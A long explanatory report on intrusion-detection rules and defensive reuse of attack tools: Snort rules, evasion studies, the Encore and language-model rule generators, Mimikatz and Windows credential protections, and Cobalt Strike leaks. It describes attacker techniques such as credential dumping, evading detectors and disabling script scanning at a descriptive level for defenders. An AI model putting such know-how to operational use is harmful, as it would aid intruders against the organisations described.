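Sometimes an analyst knows exactly what triggers a flaw but cannot express it in a rule. The picture viewer FastStone failed when a bitmap's width times its height times 3 exceeded 4,294,967,295, the largest number that fits in 32 bits. Snort's rule language could not multiply, but for the product to exceed that limit, the width or the height must be greater than about 37,837, the square root of a third of the limit. The analyst therefore wrote rules that flag any bitmap more than 35,000 pixels wide or high. These rules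 cover every size that could trigger the flaw and give false alarms only on harmless bitmaps that are extraordinarily wide or high.

A rule can also look for the result of an attack. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, let outsiders read parts of a server's memory by sending a small test message and asking for too much data back. *Snort Intrusion Detection System with Intel Software Guard Extension (Intel SGX)* (2018) reproduces a rule for it from Snort's free collection. The rule checks whether the server's reply to such a message is longer than 128 bytes. An attacker who rewrites the exploit in another programming language still needs the server to send back the stolen data.

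### A thousand false alarms a day

Rules for flaws tend to be broader than rules for exploits, and because attacks are so rare, a broad rule can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a network produces 10 million events a day, and 10 of them are attacks. A rule that catches 90% of the attacks and misfires on 0.01% of the harmless events would detect 9 attacks a day and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

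- True alerts: 90% of 10 is 9.
- False alarms: 0.01% of 9,999,990 is about 1,000.

An analyst who opens one of these alerts has less than a 1% chance of finding an attack. Improving the rule so that it catches all 10 attacks would add only one true alert. For half of the alerts to be true, the rule could misfire on only about one harmless event in 1.1 million. These alerts come from a single rule, and Snort's free collection had 3,462 rules in 2018, though most would misfire far less often.

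Rule writers therefore spend much of their effort avoiding alerts on harmless traffic. Cisco Talos, the team that maintains Snort's official rules, once published 114 rules for a single flaw, and readers asked why others had managed with one. The rules' author replied that the attack was easy to detect, but its basic features also appeared in ordinary printing and file transfers, so a single rule would have raised many false alerts. The 114 rules covered the different ways an attacker could reach the vulnerable field.

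Some flaws are easier to cover because an attacker can trigger them only under very specific conditions. Cisco Talos' *VRT Guide to IDS Ruleset Tuning* gives the example of the exploit used by the Conficker worm. An alert from the rule for that exploit almost certainly means an attack is under way. The guide contrasts this rule with a deliberately general one for cross-site scripting, an attack that plants a script in a web page. The general rule covers many flaws at once, but its alerts are much more likely to be false.

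### Altered exploits

In *Testing Network-based Intrusion Detection Signatures Using Mutant Exploits*, Vigna, Robertson and Balzarotti (2004) measured how well rules detected a known exploit after an attacker changed it. They tested ten public exploits, each for a different flaw, against Snort and RealSecure, a leading commercial detector with secret rules. Both detectors caught all ten in their original form.

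The researchers then wrote a program that automatically changed how an exploit was divided up, encoded or padded, sometimes combining several changes. Depending on the exploit, it could produce between about a hundred and several hundred thousand versions. The program tested versions against a real vulnerable machine, discarded any that no longer worked, and stopped as soon as a working one got past the detector.

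| Detector | Original exploits detected | Exploits with an altered version that escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Snort | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| RealSecure | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

A single success among thousands of attempts counted as an escape, so these figures do not mean that Snort missed 60% of altered attacks. But an attacker needs only one version that works, and can search for it with a similar program. Most of the alterations were already well known. An earlier manual evaluation had tried many of the same techniques on similar versions of the two products and concluded that both were quite resistant.

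Several altered attacks escaped detection because the detector and the target interpreted the same message differently, a problem that better rule conditions would not have fixed. Servers often accept requests that break the official format, but the detectors followed the format strictly and discarded such requests without checking them. The gallery rule would fail in the same way if Snort could not find the width in a badly formed request that the gallery program accepted. Correcting how the detector interprets requests helps every rule that relies on that interpretation.

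Vigna and colleagues blamed part of the weakness on haste, because vendors had to publish a rule as soon as an attack became known and sometimes wrote one that matched only the well-known exploit. The researchers' test was also an example of defensive reuse, since they built it from exploits that anyone could download. They did not measure false alarms, so the test did not penalize detectors for flagging harmless traffic.

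Rules also become outdated as people find new flaws. Holm (2014), in *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks*, ran 356 severe attacks against Snort with an old official rule set. On average, Snort detected 17% of the 183 attacks that were newer than the rules. Rules can catch attacks their writers had never seen because some rules are general and new exploits can share parts with old ones. But Holm lowered the estimate to 8.2% after checking how easily attackers could evade the successful rules and how often those rules would raise false alarms.

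The other 173 attacks were old enough that the rules could have covered them, but Snort detected only 54% of them. So publishing an attack did not reliably lead to a working rule, even when the rule writers had time to write one.

### The 22-day gap

*Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (Shoaib, Suh and colleagues, 2026) examined how long detection rules usually take to appear, using 45 CVEs disclosed between 2019 and 2025. Most were flaws in web applications or in devices such as VPN gateways, and they included the Confluence flaw from the June 2024 intrusion. The researchers looked for rules from Sigma, Elastic and Splunk that work on the logs of servers and other machines. Only 37 of the 45 flaws received one. For 33 of those, a Python exploit came out before the rule, by a median of 22 days.

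Attackers can act in less than 22 days. Attempts to exploit Heartbleed began within a day of it becoming public, and the patching of popular websites levelled off after about two weeks.

The median leaves out the eight flaws that never received a rule. The 45 flaws were also well studied, since Splunk had recorded attacks on 33 of them, and rules for a typical flaw probably take longer to appear. However, the researchers did not count network rules, such as the Emerging Threats rule in the Confluence case, which may have come sooner.

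They also checked whether defenders could have written the rules without an exploit. Their final rules contained 136 specific values, such as web addresses and file names, but only five of these appeared in the flaws' descriptions in the US National Vulnerability Database. For 38 of 43 flaws, the description contained none. As with CitectSCADA, the exploits provided details missing from the official descriptions, although vendors' advisories, researchers' blog posts or a recorded attack might have supplied some of them.

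### How Encore works

Shoaib and colleagues built Encore, which takes a public exploit written in Python and produces detection rules for the logs that a website's operator already keeps. The idea is that an exploit's code has to specify whatever it needs to reach the flaw, so a program should be able to extract the rule from that code.

Encore never runs the exploit, because that would require a working copy of the vulnerable system for every flaw, and the exploit itself may be designed to attack whoever runs it. The researchers cite an estimate that about 2.5% of some 20,000 exploit repositories on GitHub are probably malicious. But the 2009 handbook warned that even veteran analysts miss things when they read an exploit instead of recording it. Encore makes up for the missing recording in four steps.

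1. It picks out the calls that matter. A Python exploit does most of its work through ready-made libraries, for example by calling a function that sends a web request. Encore looks up each call in a map that lists what the call does to files, programs and network connections. The researchers built the map in about nine days of work, partly by running each library function once under a monitor and partly by hand.
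2. It works out the values. An exploit may assemble a web address from several pieces in different parts of the code, so Encore follows the pieces until it has the complete address.
3. It changes sides. The exploit runs on the attacker's computer, where a call sends a request. The defender sees only an entry in the target's log that a request arrived. Encore translates one into the other and drops anything that would leave no trace on the target.
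4. It writes the rules, which an ordinary log-search product can run.

The full version of Encore found attacks on 43 of the 45 flaws, while two simpler versions without the third step's translation found attacks on 28 and 33. The second step matters even more, since Encore found attacks on only 10 flaws without it.

Encore writes up to three kinds of rule for a flaw. A request rule matches any request to the vulnerable page or, more loosely, to the folder or application that contains it. A payload rule also requires a piece of the exploit's own content. Encore accepts a piece only if it has at least eight characters and includes punctuation typical of commands, or a path that leads out of the current folder. Without this test, harmless text the exploit sends, such as an ordinary browser name, would become a rule. A host rule matches what the exploit does on the target machine. For PrintNightmare,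 a flaw in the Windows printing service, the rule matches when a program writes one of a few specific driver files.

For the invented gallery, the request rule would match every request to resize a picture. The payload rule would match a resize request that contained part of the published command. Encore could not produce the analyst's better rule, which allowed only digits for the width, because the exploit contains no example of a legitimate width.

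### Forty-three flaws, twelve with evidence

The researchers tested the rules on logs of attacks that used different exploit code from the code Encore had processed. Splunk had recorded the logs for 33 flaws. For each of the other 12, the researchers attacked their own test machines with an exploit by a different author.

Encore's rules found attacks on 43 of the 45 flaws. For 31 of these, including the Confluence flaw, only a request rule matched, which shows only that somebody contacted the vulnerable part of the application. For the other 12, a payload or host rule matched, which is evidence of the exploit itself.

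| Kind of rule | Flaws for which it gave the best evidence | Alerts on 27,081 harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 31 | 9,113 |
| Payload | 8 | 0 |
| Host | 4 | 0 |

The harmless requests came from normal use of the vulnerable applications and from programs that crawl a site's pages. In one five-minute workload, request rules flagged 6,219 of 23,512 requests. Shoaib and colleagues therefore call these matches leads for an analyst who is already searching for an attack, and they advise teams that respond to every alert to leave out request rules.

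The payload rules did much better. For six flaws, the researchers sent each exploit's request again with a harmless value in place of the attack. The payload rules matched all six attacks and none of the harmless copies, while the request rules matched both the attacks and the copies.

Zero false alarms in 27,081 requests is a good result, but many could still occur in practice. If a rule misfires at random on a share p of harmless events, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n events is (1 − p) to the power n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. For 27,081 requests, 3/n is about 0.011%, slightly more than the rate that gave a thousand false alarms a day in the earlier calculation. The true rate is probably much lower, because the test concentrated on the vulnerable features, which most visitors to a real site would never use.

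Other tests gave similar results, though some were easy. None of Encore's rules matched any of 50,000 requests to a NASA web server, but that log dates from 1995, before most of the vulnerable products existed. A fairer test used 224,046 events recorded on a simulated Windows network. Neither Encore's rules nor Splunk's rules for specific flaws raised any alerts, while 19 of Splunk's general rules for suspicious behaviour raised 489.

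Few flaws had evidence, partly because many logs leave out the necessary information. Splunk's published web logs contain only the first line of each request, but exploits often put their payload further down. The researchers' own web application logs included the whole request, and in those logs the payload rules found all seven flaws whose exploits contained suitable content. Across all 45 flaws, 19 exploits contained such content. Operators who started logging complete requests would therefore gain more from the same exploits.

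### Against Splunk's analysts and altered requests

Splunk recorded attacks on 33 flaws and has rules for 30 of them. Those rules detect the attacks on all 30, but Splunk had tested them on the same recordings. Encore's rules, which were not adjusted to the recordings, detected attacks on 28 of the 30 and on all 10 flaws for which Splunk had no rule.

The researchers then ran the rules for each of the 30 flaws on the logs of attacks on the other flaws. Splunk's rules raised an alert for the wrong flaw in 20 of 854 combinations, and Encore's did so in two. These errors are less serious than ordinary false alarms, since an attack was happening, but they would send an analyst to check the wrong product.

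Encore's request rules mostly resemble those Splunk's analysts write by hand. Splunk's web rules cover 28 of the flaws, and for 20 of these Encore checks the same address. On three of the test applications, both sets of rules flagged the same 27 harmless requests. Encore's main advantage over the analysts is speed. It processes a typical exploit in less than a second, so it could have produced rules on the day each exploit was published. But the test used old flaws, and no defender has yet gained those 22 days by using Encore.

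Attackers can change a public exploit after Encore has processed it. To test this, the researchers adapted 11 known ways of disguising an attack and applied each to exploits of 10 web flaws. Encore's rules caught 105 of the 110 altered versions, and the payload rules caught 72 of the 77 that had a payload to match. These results are not directly comparable with the far worse ones from Vigna and colleagues, because the two tests counted evasions differently. Vigna's program tried up to hundreds of thousands of versions and needed only one success per exploit. By that standard, Encore's five misses could mean that one to five of the ten exploits escaped. The alterations also left the requested page unchanged, which favours rules that match it.

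Exploits by different people lead to much the same rules, which is better evidence that the rules capture the flaw. For each of eight flaws, the researchers gave Encore eight more public exploits, all by different authors. Rules from 59 of these 64 exploits detected the attack, and in 58 cases they checked an address that the original rules also checked. The FlashGet analyst made the same comparison on a smaller scale. If exploits by many authors use the same address, the flaw probably requires it.

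Encore works only with public exploits written in Python, and it handles web requests and host activity much better than other traffic. One of the two flaws it missed involved a file-transfer protocol outside its map. The other was in Microsoft Outlook, where the exploit only sends a message. CISA's list of flaws known to be exploited includes 1,186 disclosed from 2019 to September 2025. A Python exploit was public for 771 of them, and Encore's map covers every relevant call in the exploits for 651. The researchers plan to produce rules for those flaws but have not yet tested how good the rules would be.

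### Language models as rule writers

People have long tried to automate rule writing. *GenTI* (2026) describes an early system, Honeycomb, that compared attacks on decoy machines and turned the text the attacks shared into Snort rules. In 2013, MetaSymploit derived network rules from Metasploit's scripts. Many recent systems use language models. *GRIDAI* (2025), for example, divides the work among four model-based agents. They first classify each new attack as one that needs a new rule or as a variation that an existing rule should have caught. For a variation, they repair the existing rule.

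Shoaib and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra the same exploits that Encore received, along with a description of the logs and a sample rule. The models' rules detected exploits of 32 and 31 of the 45 flaws, respectively, while Encore's detected exploits of 43. Each model's rules also flagged 12 of 51 legitimate requests to one mapping application as exploits. However, each model had only one attempt per flaw and no tools, so it could not test and correct its rules.

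*Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules* (Yamamoto and Katsurai, 2026) describes a system built around such corrections. It starts from a recorded web request that attacks a device such as a camera or router. A language model guesses which value in the request carries the attack, then writes a test that should separate the attack from normal values of the same kind. The system checks the test against an imitation of the device and samples of harmless traffic. If something fails, the model is given the failure and tries again, up to 13 times. An ordinary program then writes the Suricata rule, so the model cannot introduce a syntax error.

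They tested this on 281 CVEs, after reconstructing 245 of the attacks by hand from public exploit code or advisories. The system produced a working rule in 81.5% of cases, but only 41.3% without the cycle of checking and correction. With the same small language model, GRIDAI reached 69.5%, and RuleXploit, which works from exploit code, reached 72.7%. Those two systems wrote rules for most attacks, but many of the rules searched for the wrong text or in the wrong part of the request.

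These percentages measure how often a rule detected the attack it came from, not whether it would detect a changed version, and there is some reason to doubt that it would. In the gallery case, the system might find in the checking stage that a legitimate width contains only digits, but it uses this only to confirm that it has found the right value. The final rule matches text from the recorded attack, so it resembles the analyst's rule for the exploit.

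Yamamoto and Katsurai found no false alarms, but tested on only 281 harmless messages. By the same calculation as before, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 100,000 false alarms in 10 million events. RuleXploit's rules misfired on 5.3% of the messages, which would make them unusable on a busy network.

Amazon can test candidate rules on much more traffic. *RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Amazon's cloud division uses to write detection rules for web attacks. The system builds its rules from short templates shared by users of Nuclei, an open-source scanner. Each template describes a flaw and gives examples of the malicious request. Like SATAN's add-ons, a template lets anyone check a system for one more weakness.

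For each flaw, a language model writes five candidate rules and can revise each one up to five times. The candidates then go through several checks:

- The model invents seven malicious and three harmless requests, and the rule has to sort at least eight of the ten correctly.
- A model estimates how likely the rule is to miss attacks, and how likely it is to match something that merely tends to accompany them.
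- Rules that do not depend on the body of a request run against a sample of up to five billion real requests a month. A rule passes if it matches between 10 and 500 internet addresses and Amazon has other reasons to consider more than 70% of them malicious.
- A security engineer reviews whatever is left.

In an experiment with 50 flaws, adding the model's estimates reduced the number of faulty rules by 67% without losing any good ones. The model assessed rules poorly when asked how confident it was in them, but did better when asked to find problems.

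The team also tried to write rules from text descriptions, without sample requests. The model produced rules for eight of ten flaws, and reviewers considered four of them usable. Ten flaws are too few for a firm conclusion, and some failures involved flaws that no rule for web requests could have covered. Still, the trial is consistent with Encore's finding that official descriptions leave out most of what a rule needs.

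In the last four months of 2025, Garg and colleagues measured a 336% productivity advantage for the system over human rule writers, though they did not disclose the number of rules. 2025 had more than 15 times as many serious new flaws as Amazon's team could have covered by hand. But Amazon limited how many flaws the system processed, because the engineers who reviewed its rules could not have kept up otherwise.

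## Mimikatz: a password-stealing tool that changed Windows

A detection rule doesn't fix the weakness, and someone still has to act on the alert. Microsoft eventually went further in response to Mimikatz, the password stealer from the Confluence case, written by the French programmer Benjamin Delpy. The company redesigned parts of Windows so that many login secrets were no longer in memory to read. The work took years, and the strongest protection became a default only in 2022.

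### Why Windows kept passwords

When someone logs in to Windows, lsass checks the password and keeps enough information to connect that person to file shares, mail and other services without asking for it again, which is called single sign-on. Several components inside lsass each handle one login method, and *mimikatz* (Delpy, 2013) lists what each one kept. One stored the password hash. Another, for Kerberos, a system in which users prove their identity with temporary tickets, also stored the password, though Delpy could see no reason for this. A third, WDigest, needed the password itself to combine with a value that differed from server to server.

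Windows encrypted the passwords in memory but kept the keys in the same process. Delpy compared this to emailing an encrypted ZIP file together with its password. Mimikatz collected the encrypted passwords and the keys, then displayed the passwords in readable form.

Only someone with administrator rights on a machine could steal login secrets this way, and that person already controls the machine. But the secrets belong to everyone logged in, and they also work on other machines. Compass Security, reporting on a 2012 talk by Delpy, mentioned Citrix servers, which many employees use at once. If a domain administrator has logged in to one compromised server, the intruder may be able to take over the whole network, as happened in the Confluence case. Logging in with a stolen hash instead of a password is called passing the hash.

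### Report, release and attacks

Delpy dates Mimikatz to 2007. He discovered the WDigest problem in 2011 and reported it to Microsoft, which dismissed it, according to CIO's *What is Mimikatz?*. The tool became public that year, and its source code was online by the time of a 2012 talk. When someone there asked what Microsoft thought of his findings, Delpy replied that the company considered all of it normal.

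In his February 2013 slides, Delpy gave "proving some theories to Microsoft" as one of his reasons for writing Mimikatz, and ironically thanked the company for finding everything normal. He also said the program had been in French partly to limit its use by script kiddies.

Microsoft was already changing its position because of attacks on its customers. In December 2012 it published a white paper on passing the hash, according to Dirteam's *Security Thoughts* (2013). A Microsoft employee wrote in a blog post that the company produced the paper because it had seen more and more targeted attacks in recent months, many of which used this technique. Jungles (2013) and a colleague gave a talk, *Pass the Hash and Other Credential Theft and Reuse*, at the Black Hat conference in July 2013. According to its summary, many customers had made these attacks their top priority, and Microsoft had set up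 a workgroup to find defences that customers could use immediately and "future platform modifications".

Both criminals and states adopted Mimikatz. Malpedia's *MimiKatz*, an entry in a malware catalogue, lists users of the tool including APT10 and GALLIUM, which researchers link to China, and Anunak, a gang that robbed banks. The Center for Internet Security's *Mimikatz* describes an intruder who used the tool to move through a local government's network.

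The most destructive case was NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine in June 2017 and caused billions of dollars of damage worldwide. The US and British governments attributed it to Russia's military. NotPetya contained recompiled Mimikatz code, according to the security company Stealthbits, and used logins it stole to move between computers. It could therefore infect fully patched machines if someone with rights on them had logged in to an infected one.

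### Fewer passwords in memory

The first changes came with Windows 8.1 and Windows Server 2012 R2 in October 2013. In these versions, WDigest no longer kept passwords by default, according to a table in Delpy's *mimikatz 2.0* (2014). CIO dates this change to Windows 10, but Delpy's table is older than Windows 10.

People with earlier versions had to wait for a series of updates that began in May 2014, listed in Microsoft's *Update to Improve Credentials Protection and Management* (2014). The May update stopped every Microsoft component in lsass except WDigest from storing readable passwords, according to Microsoft's *An Overview of KB2871997* (2014). It also fixed a fault that sometimes left secrets in memory after a user had logged off. Microsoft left WDigest alone because it cannot work without the password, and disabling it would have broken some customers' systems. Administrators had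 to check their logs for anything that still used WDigest and then turn WDigest off themselves. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Mitigations against Mimikatz Style Attacks* later warned that installing the update without this step still left passwords in memory.

Hashes and Kerberos tickets stayed in memory even with WDigest off, since single sign-on depends on them. An intruder with administrator rights could also turn WDigest back on, as CIO points out, and wait for people to log in. Microsoft told customers that removing readable passwords was useful but "not guaranteed to stop attackers", who could record keystrokes instead.

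One of the new features, Restricted Admin mode for Remote Desktop, also helped attackers. Remote Desktop used to send an administrator's password to the remote machine, where an intruder could steal it. The new mode let administrators connect without sending the password, but as Delpy noted in his slides, it also let attackers log in with only a stolen hash. Microsoft turned the mode off by default on Windows 8.1 on 8 July 2014, the day before he presented the slides.

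### A protected process, then a separate one

Windows 8.1 also introduced an optional protection for lsass itself. When it is on, ordinary programs cannot read lsass's memory or insert code into it, even if an administrator runs them. Dirteam's *Security Thoughts* (2014) recommended it specifically against Mimikatz and a similar tool, Windows Credentials Editor.

The secrets are still in lsass, though, and an intruder can reach them by loading a driver, which runs with higher privileges than ordinary programs. Delpy reminded his audience that Mimikatz came with such a driver.

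The protection also stops legitimate smart-card drivers and password filters from loading into lsass unless they carry a Microsoft signature, so administrators have to test them before turning it on. Microsoft turns the protection on automatically only for new installations, not upgrades, of Windows 11 version 22H2 or later, on capable machines that belong to an organisation's network.

Credential Guard, introduced with Windows 10 in 2015, uses the processor's support for virtual machines to run a small, isolated process beside Windows. That process holds the password hashes and the main Kerberos ticket, which Windows uses to obtain tickets for individual services. When lsass needs to prove a user's identity, it sends a request to the isolated process. Malware with administrator rights can control lsass but cannot read the isolated process's memory.

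Microsoft's *How Credential Guard works* gives a long list of what remains exposed:

- Credential Guard does not protect accounts that exist only on one machine, or the database of password hashes on domain controllers, the servers that manage a Windows network's accounts.
- An intruder can still steal tickets for individual services, which are less valuable than the main ticket because each opens only one service.
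- A keylogger can record a password as the user types it.
- Malware can act with a logged-in user's rights without stealing anything. Microsoft therefore recommends that administrators do sensitive work on separate computers.

According to Microsoft's *Credential Guard overview*, Credential Guard has been on by default since Windows 11 version 22H2 (September 2022) and Windows Server 2025, but only on machines with suitable hardware and licences. If an organisation turned it off before upgrading, it stays off. Windows Pro, which many small businesses use, does not support it. Credential Guard stops some old login methods from working, which helps explain why Microsoft took seven years to make it the default.

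The first redesign came more than two years after the public release, and the strongest one took about 11 years to become standard. NotPetya struck in between, when most of these protections existed but many machines were not using them.

### What survives a rewritten tool

The simplest response to Mimikatz is a signature for its program file. Antivirus products usually catch the standard version, which stops careless intruders. But anyone can recompile the source code, as NotPetya's creators did. CrowdStrike's *Mimikatz in the Wild* describes intruders who used a version written in PowerShell, the scripting language built into Windows, and others who changed the commands. An intruder can also copy lsass's memory with another program and use Mimikatz to extract secrets from the copy on a different machine, so the Mimikatz file never has to be on the victim's machine.

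An alert on access to lsass covers most of these variations, including the use of a different program to make the copy, but it can cause false alarms, for example from some antivirus products. When Microsoft (2022) took questions about the new Windows 11 defaults, a customer complained that attempts by legitimate software to load into lsass created "an incredible amount of noise" in the logs. An intruder using a driver may also be able to read lsass's memory without triggering the usual log entry.

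Redesigning Windows works differently because no version of Mimikatz can read a password that is not in the memory it searches. The table assumes that Credential Guard is on and protects the secret the intruder wants.

| Response | Standard Mimikatz | Rewritten Mimikatz | Keylogger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature for the file | Usually detects it | Often misses it | Misses it |
| Alert on access to lsass | Detects it | Usually detects it | Misses it |
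| Credential Guard | Keeps the secret out of reach | Keeps the secret out of reach | Does not protect a typed password |

A redesign protects only the parts of a system that the vendor has changed. In 2021 Mimikatz could extract readable passwords for Microsoft's Azure cloud from Windows 365, then only a few weeks old, according to BetaNews' *Open-source tool can pull Microsoft Azure credentials from Windows 365*. Delpy had found a way to obtain them through the process that handles remote sessions, which protecting lsass did not block. The attacker again needed administrator rights.

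### PowerShell Empire and the move to other languages

PowerShell Empire, a free command-and-control framework that penetration testers released in August 2015, led to a shorter contest between attackers and defenders. Its agents, the programs that carry out commands on compromised machines, ran in PowerShell and could load a version of Mimikatz. They ran largely in memory, so antivirus software that checked only files had little to inspect. Attackers could also disguise each script so that its text matched no known signature.

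Windows 10 and PowerShell 5 had two defences against disguised scripts. Script block logging records code when PowerShell is about to run it, after any disguised script has been unpacked. At the same stage, the Antimalware Scan Interface passes the code to the installed antivirus product, which can block it. Both defences work against many different tools because PowerShell can't run a script's real instructions until they are unpacked.

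Microsoft had announced both features in June 2015, two months before Empire came out, so Empire did not prompt them, though earlier PowerShell attack tools may have. Empire did give defenders a realistic way to test the new logs.

Full logging was off by default, and an attacker could sometimes disable the scanning or run an older version of PowerShell that had neither feature. Many attackers also moved to C#, which could do much the same work without PowerShell. In 2019, Microsoft extended the scanning to C# programs loaded from memory. Empire's original developers stopped work on it that year, but others have since continued it with agents in several languages.

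Logging and scanning make one attack route easier to observe, but unlike Credential Guard, they don't put credentials out of an intruder's reach. They become less useful when attackers find another route.

### Did Mimikatz cause the redesign?

Delpy clearly believed that Mimikatz had influenced Microsoft. He called a December 2014 talk *Mimikatz, or How to Push Microsoft to Change Some Little Stuff*. In July he had told an audience that after many customer cases and stolen credentials, "Microsoft had to react!", adding "a little bit, ok". In his slides, he also asked whether anyone had ever tried to get a reaction or a budget by describing a "theoretical" risk.

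Microsoft's explanation is compatible with this, but its blog post and conference talk both attributed the work to attacks on customers, and neither credited Delpy. Passing the hash was also much older than Mimikatz, and other tools could do it. However, Microsoft's *KB2871997 and Wdigest* named Mimikatz and Windows Credentials Editor when it explained that the 2014 update had fixed "most" of the places where such tools found readable passwords. Engineers evidently knew what these tools could extract and could check the update against that.

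The order of events suggests that publication at least sped up the removal of readable passwords. According to Delpy, his private report in 2011 had no effect, and Microsoft still considered the behaviour normal in 2012. Microsoft's public statements give no sign that it had already planned a redesign. Within about a year of its 2012 response, with customers under attack, Microsoft made the first changes in Windows 8.1. The evidence that publication influenced Credential Guard is weaker, because Credential Guard relies on a general technology for isolating parts of Windows that Microsoft also uses for other protections.

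If this account is right, part of the pressure on Microsoft came from criminals using the tool. Delpy's demonstrations showed the risk was real, but the company acted when customers were losing credentials. The benefit to defenders therefore came partly from the harm to those customers, and a redesign after a private report would have been better for everyone.

### Mimikatz in recent intrusions

Mimikatz is still in use. MITRE last updated *Mimikatz* (2017), an entry in its public catalogue of attack techniques and tools, in May 2026, and Malpedia links its own entry to a press report of a break-in from October 2026. It is harder to establish how often intruders use the tool.

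Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 incidents that the security company handled between November 2024 and October 2025. Its discussion of attack tools gives no figure for Mimikatz. Impacket was the leading toolkit. It accounted for 36% of all tools, and its use had risen by 83% in a year. Impacket is written in Python, and Sophos advises organisations to block Python wherever employees do not need it.

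Impacket's secretsdump can take hashes from the domain controller's database and from a machine's store of local accounts, and Credential Guard protects neither. It is unclear whether the redesign drove intruders from Mimikatz to Impacket. Impacket also contains tools for running commands on other machines, so its growth may have little to do with stolen hashes. Most of the organisations in the sample were also small, and many may never have had Credential Guard.

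Sophos also traced 67% of the incidents to compromised identities, for example through phishing or guessed passwords. That figure mostly reflects how intruders first got in, whereas they use Mimikatz after breaking into a machine. Still, it shows that attackers obtain many passwords without reading a computer's memory.

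## Cobalt Strike: detecting stolen copies of a restricted tool

Anyone could download SATAN, Metasploit or Mimikatz, so defenders could study these tools as soon as attackers could. The makers of the command-and-control framework Cobalt Strike sold it only to vetted buyers. Criminals obtained copies anyway, and defenders later used the stolen copies to write signatures and find the criminals' servers. Defenders can therefore reuse a tool that isn't openly released, but in this case much of the reuse came late and relied on the same leaks that had supplied the criminals.

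### Team server, Beacon and profile

Raphael Mudge's company, Strategic Cyber LLC, released Cobalt Strike in 2012, and the software firm now called Fortra bought it in 2020. Red teams use it mainly to imitate an intruder who has already broken in and is exploring the network while trying to stay unnoticed. These exercises show whether the blue team would catch a real intruder.

The Hacker News (2022) describes the main parts of Cobalt Strike. Suppose an accountant opens a document the red team sent. The document starts a stager, which fetches a larger program called Beacon. Beacon runs on the accountant's computer, where it can execute commands and copy files. The red team directs it from the team server, a machine they control elsewhere on the internet. Beacon is inactive most of the time, but at intervals it contacts the team server, sends some details of the computer and collects new commands.

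These messages would be easy to detect if they always looked the same, so testers can vary them by writing a settings file called a profile. The profile determines how Beacon encodes its data and where in a web request it puts the result, according to Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. The most popular profile imitates jQuery, a script library that millions of websites use, so Beacon appears to someone watching the network to be loading part of an ordinary web page. About half of the Cobalt Strike servers with profiles used this one in 2025, according to *2025 Year in Review* (2026), a survey of attackers' servers by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future.

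### Vetted buyers and cracked copies

Strategic Cyber LLC screened every sale and trial request. In a post about the process, Mudge described a request from a small-town police department. The company refused it because it could not see why the department would need the product. A few days later, an oddly written reply arrived from an account named "Minolta Copier". Mudge's team concluded that someone had broken into the department's network, and they phoned the department to say that its printer had probably been hacked.

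The company also removed some functions from trial copies. Licensed copies added identifiers to their payloads, so a payload found in an attack could point to the customer whose copy produced it.

Vetting has to work for every buyer, because criminals need only one working copy. Suppose a product has 1,000 customers, each with a 0.1% chance per year of leaking it. The chance that nobody leaks it is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%, in one year and about 5% over three years. MDSec, which makes the rival framework Nighthawk, considers trial copies installed on the customer's own machines one of the most likely sources of leaks. It also sells licences only in orders of three or more, which rules out individual buyers and makes vetting easier.

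A cracked copy of Cobalt Strike is one with its licence controls disabled. The UK's National Crime Agency says pirated copies have become the "go-to" tool for network intrusions since the mid-2010s. Free training guides and videos for the legitimate product helped criminals learn to use it with little skill or money. Someone also posted what appeared to be the decompiled source code of version 4.0 on GitHub, according to Security Affairs' *The alleged decompiled source code of Cobalt Strike toolkit leaked online*.

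In December 2021 Fortra released version 4.5 with hidden identifiers that were harder to find and remove. If someone tampered with them, the program stopped working. A few months later, Fortra wrote in *Cobalt Strike 4.6* that it had seen no credible reports of cracked copies of 4.5. Criminals were selling copies labeled 4.5, but each had turned out to be an older version.

### Google's 165 signatures

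In November 2022 Google published a large set of YARA rules for Cobalt Strike, intended to catch criminals without disturbing licensed red teams, which ran almost the same software. Google used the version number to tell the two groups apart. Cracked copies are as powerful as licensed ones but have no active licence, so their users cannot easily upgrade, as Google's Greg Sinclair explained in Help Net Security's *Google seeks to make Cobalt Strike useless to attackers*. They have to wait until somebody steals and cracks the next release. Google found that cracked copies were usually at least one version behind, so it wrote rules only for older versions.

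To get samples of every version, the researchers first used VirusTotal, Google's service for checking suspicious files, and found 275 different program archives from 34 releases, the earliest from 2012. SecurityWeek's *Google Making Cobalt Strike Pentesting Tool Harder to Abuse* quotes Google's description of them as "34 different Cobalt Strike release versions". The Hacker News and Help Net Security both reported 34 hacked or cracked versions, but Google's wording does not mean that every archive was a cracked copy.

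Each archive contained the stagers, the Beacon component and templates for scripts that load Beacon into memory. Cobalt Strike reused these parts from one attack to the next and disguised them only with a simple, reversible encoding. The files on a victim's machine therefore closely resembled those in the archive, which made signatures practical. Google estimated that each version had 10 to 100 templates, so the 34 versions would have at least 340 files to analyse.

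Google needed only 165 signatures because the stagers and templates rarely changed between releases, and a rule for one of them could cover many versions of Cobalt Strike. Beacon usually changed with each release, so a rule for it could identify the exact version.

One of the rules Google (2022) published covers a Python template. The rule requires a file to contain six pieces of text, including the names of the Windows functions that reserve memory, copy code into it and run that code. A harmless script might contain one or two of these but would rarely contain all six.

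That rule's description gives its range as versions 3.3 to "4.x". The current release at the time was 4.7.2, so the rule would presumably match a licensed customer's template as well. Beacon differed between releases, so its rules were better suited to avoiding matches on licensed customers' copies.

Writing a YARA rule is much like writing a Snort rule, but for files instead of network traffic. VirusTotal's *Stopping Cobalt Strike with YARA* (2022) recommends starting with a loose rule, to also find samples the analyst did not know about, and then narrowing it. The analyst can test the rule on VirusTotal's whole collection and on new uploads before publishing it.

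An old version is good evidence of a stolen copy but not proof, since a customer may put off an upgrade. The Beacon rules would not detect an intruder using the newest version. Stolen copies could also be close to current, because the archives Google found went up to version 4.7, which was only a few months old. After each Fortra release, Google would have had to add rules for the version it replaced.

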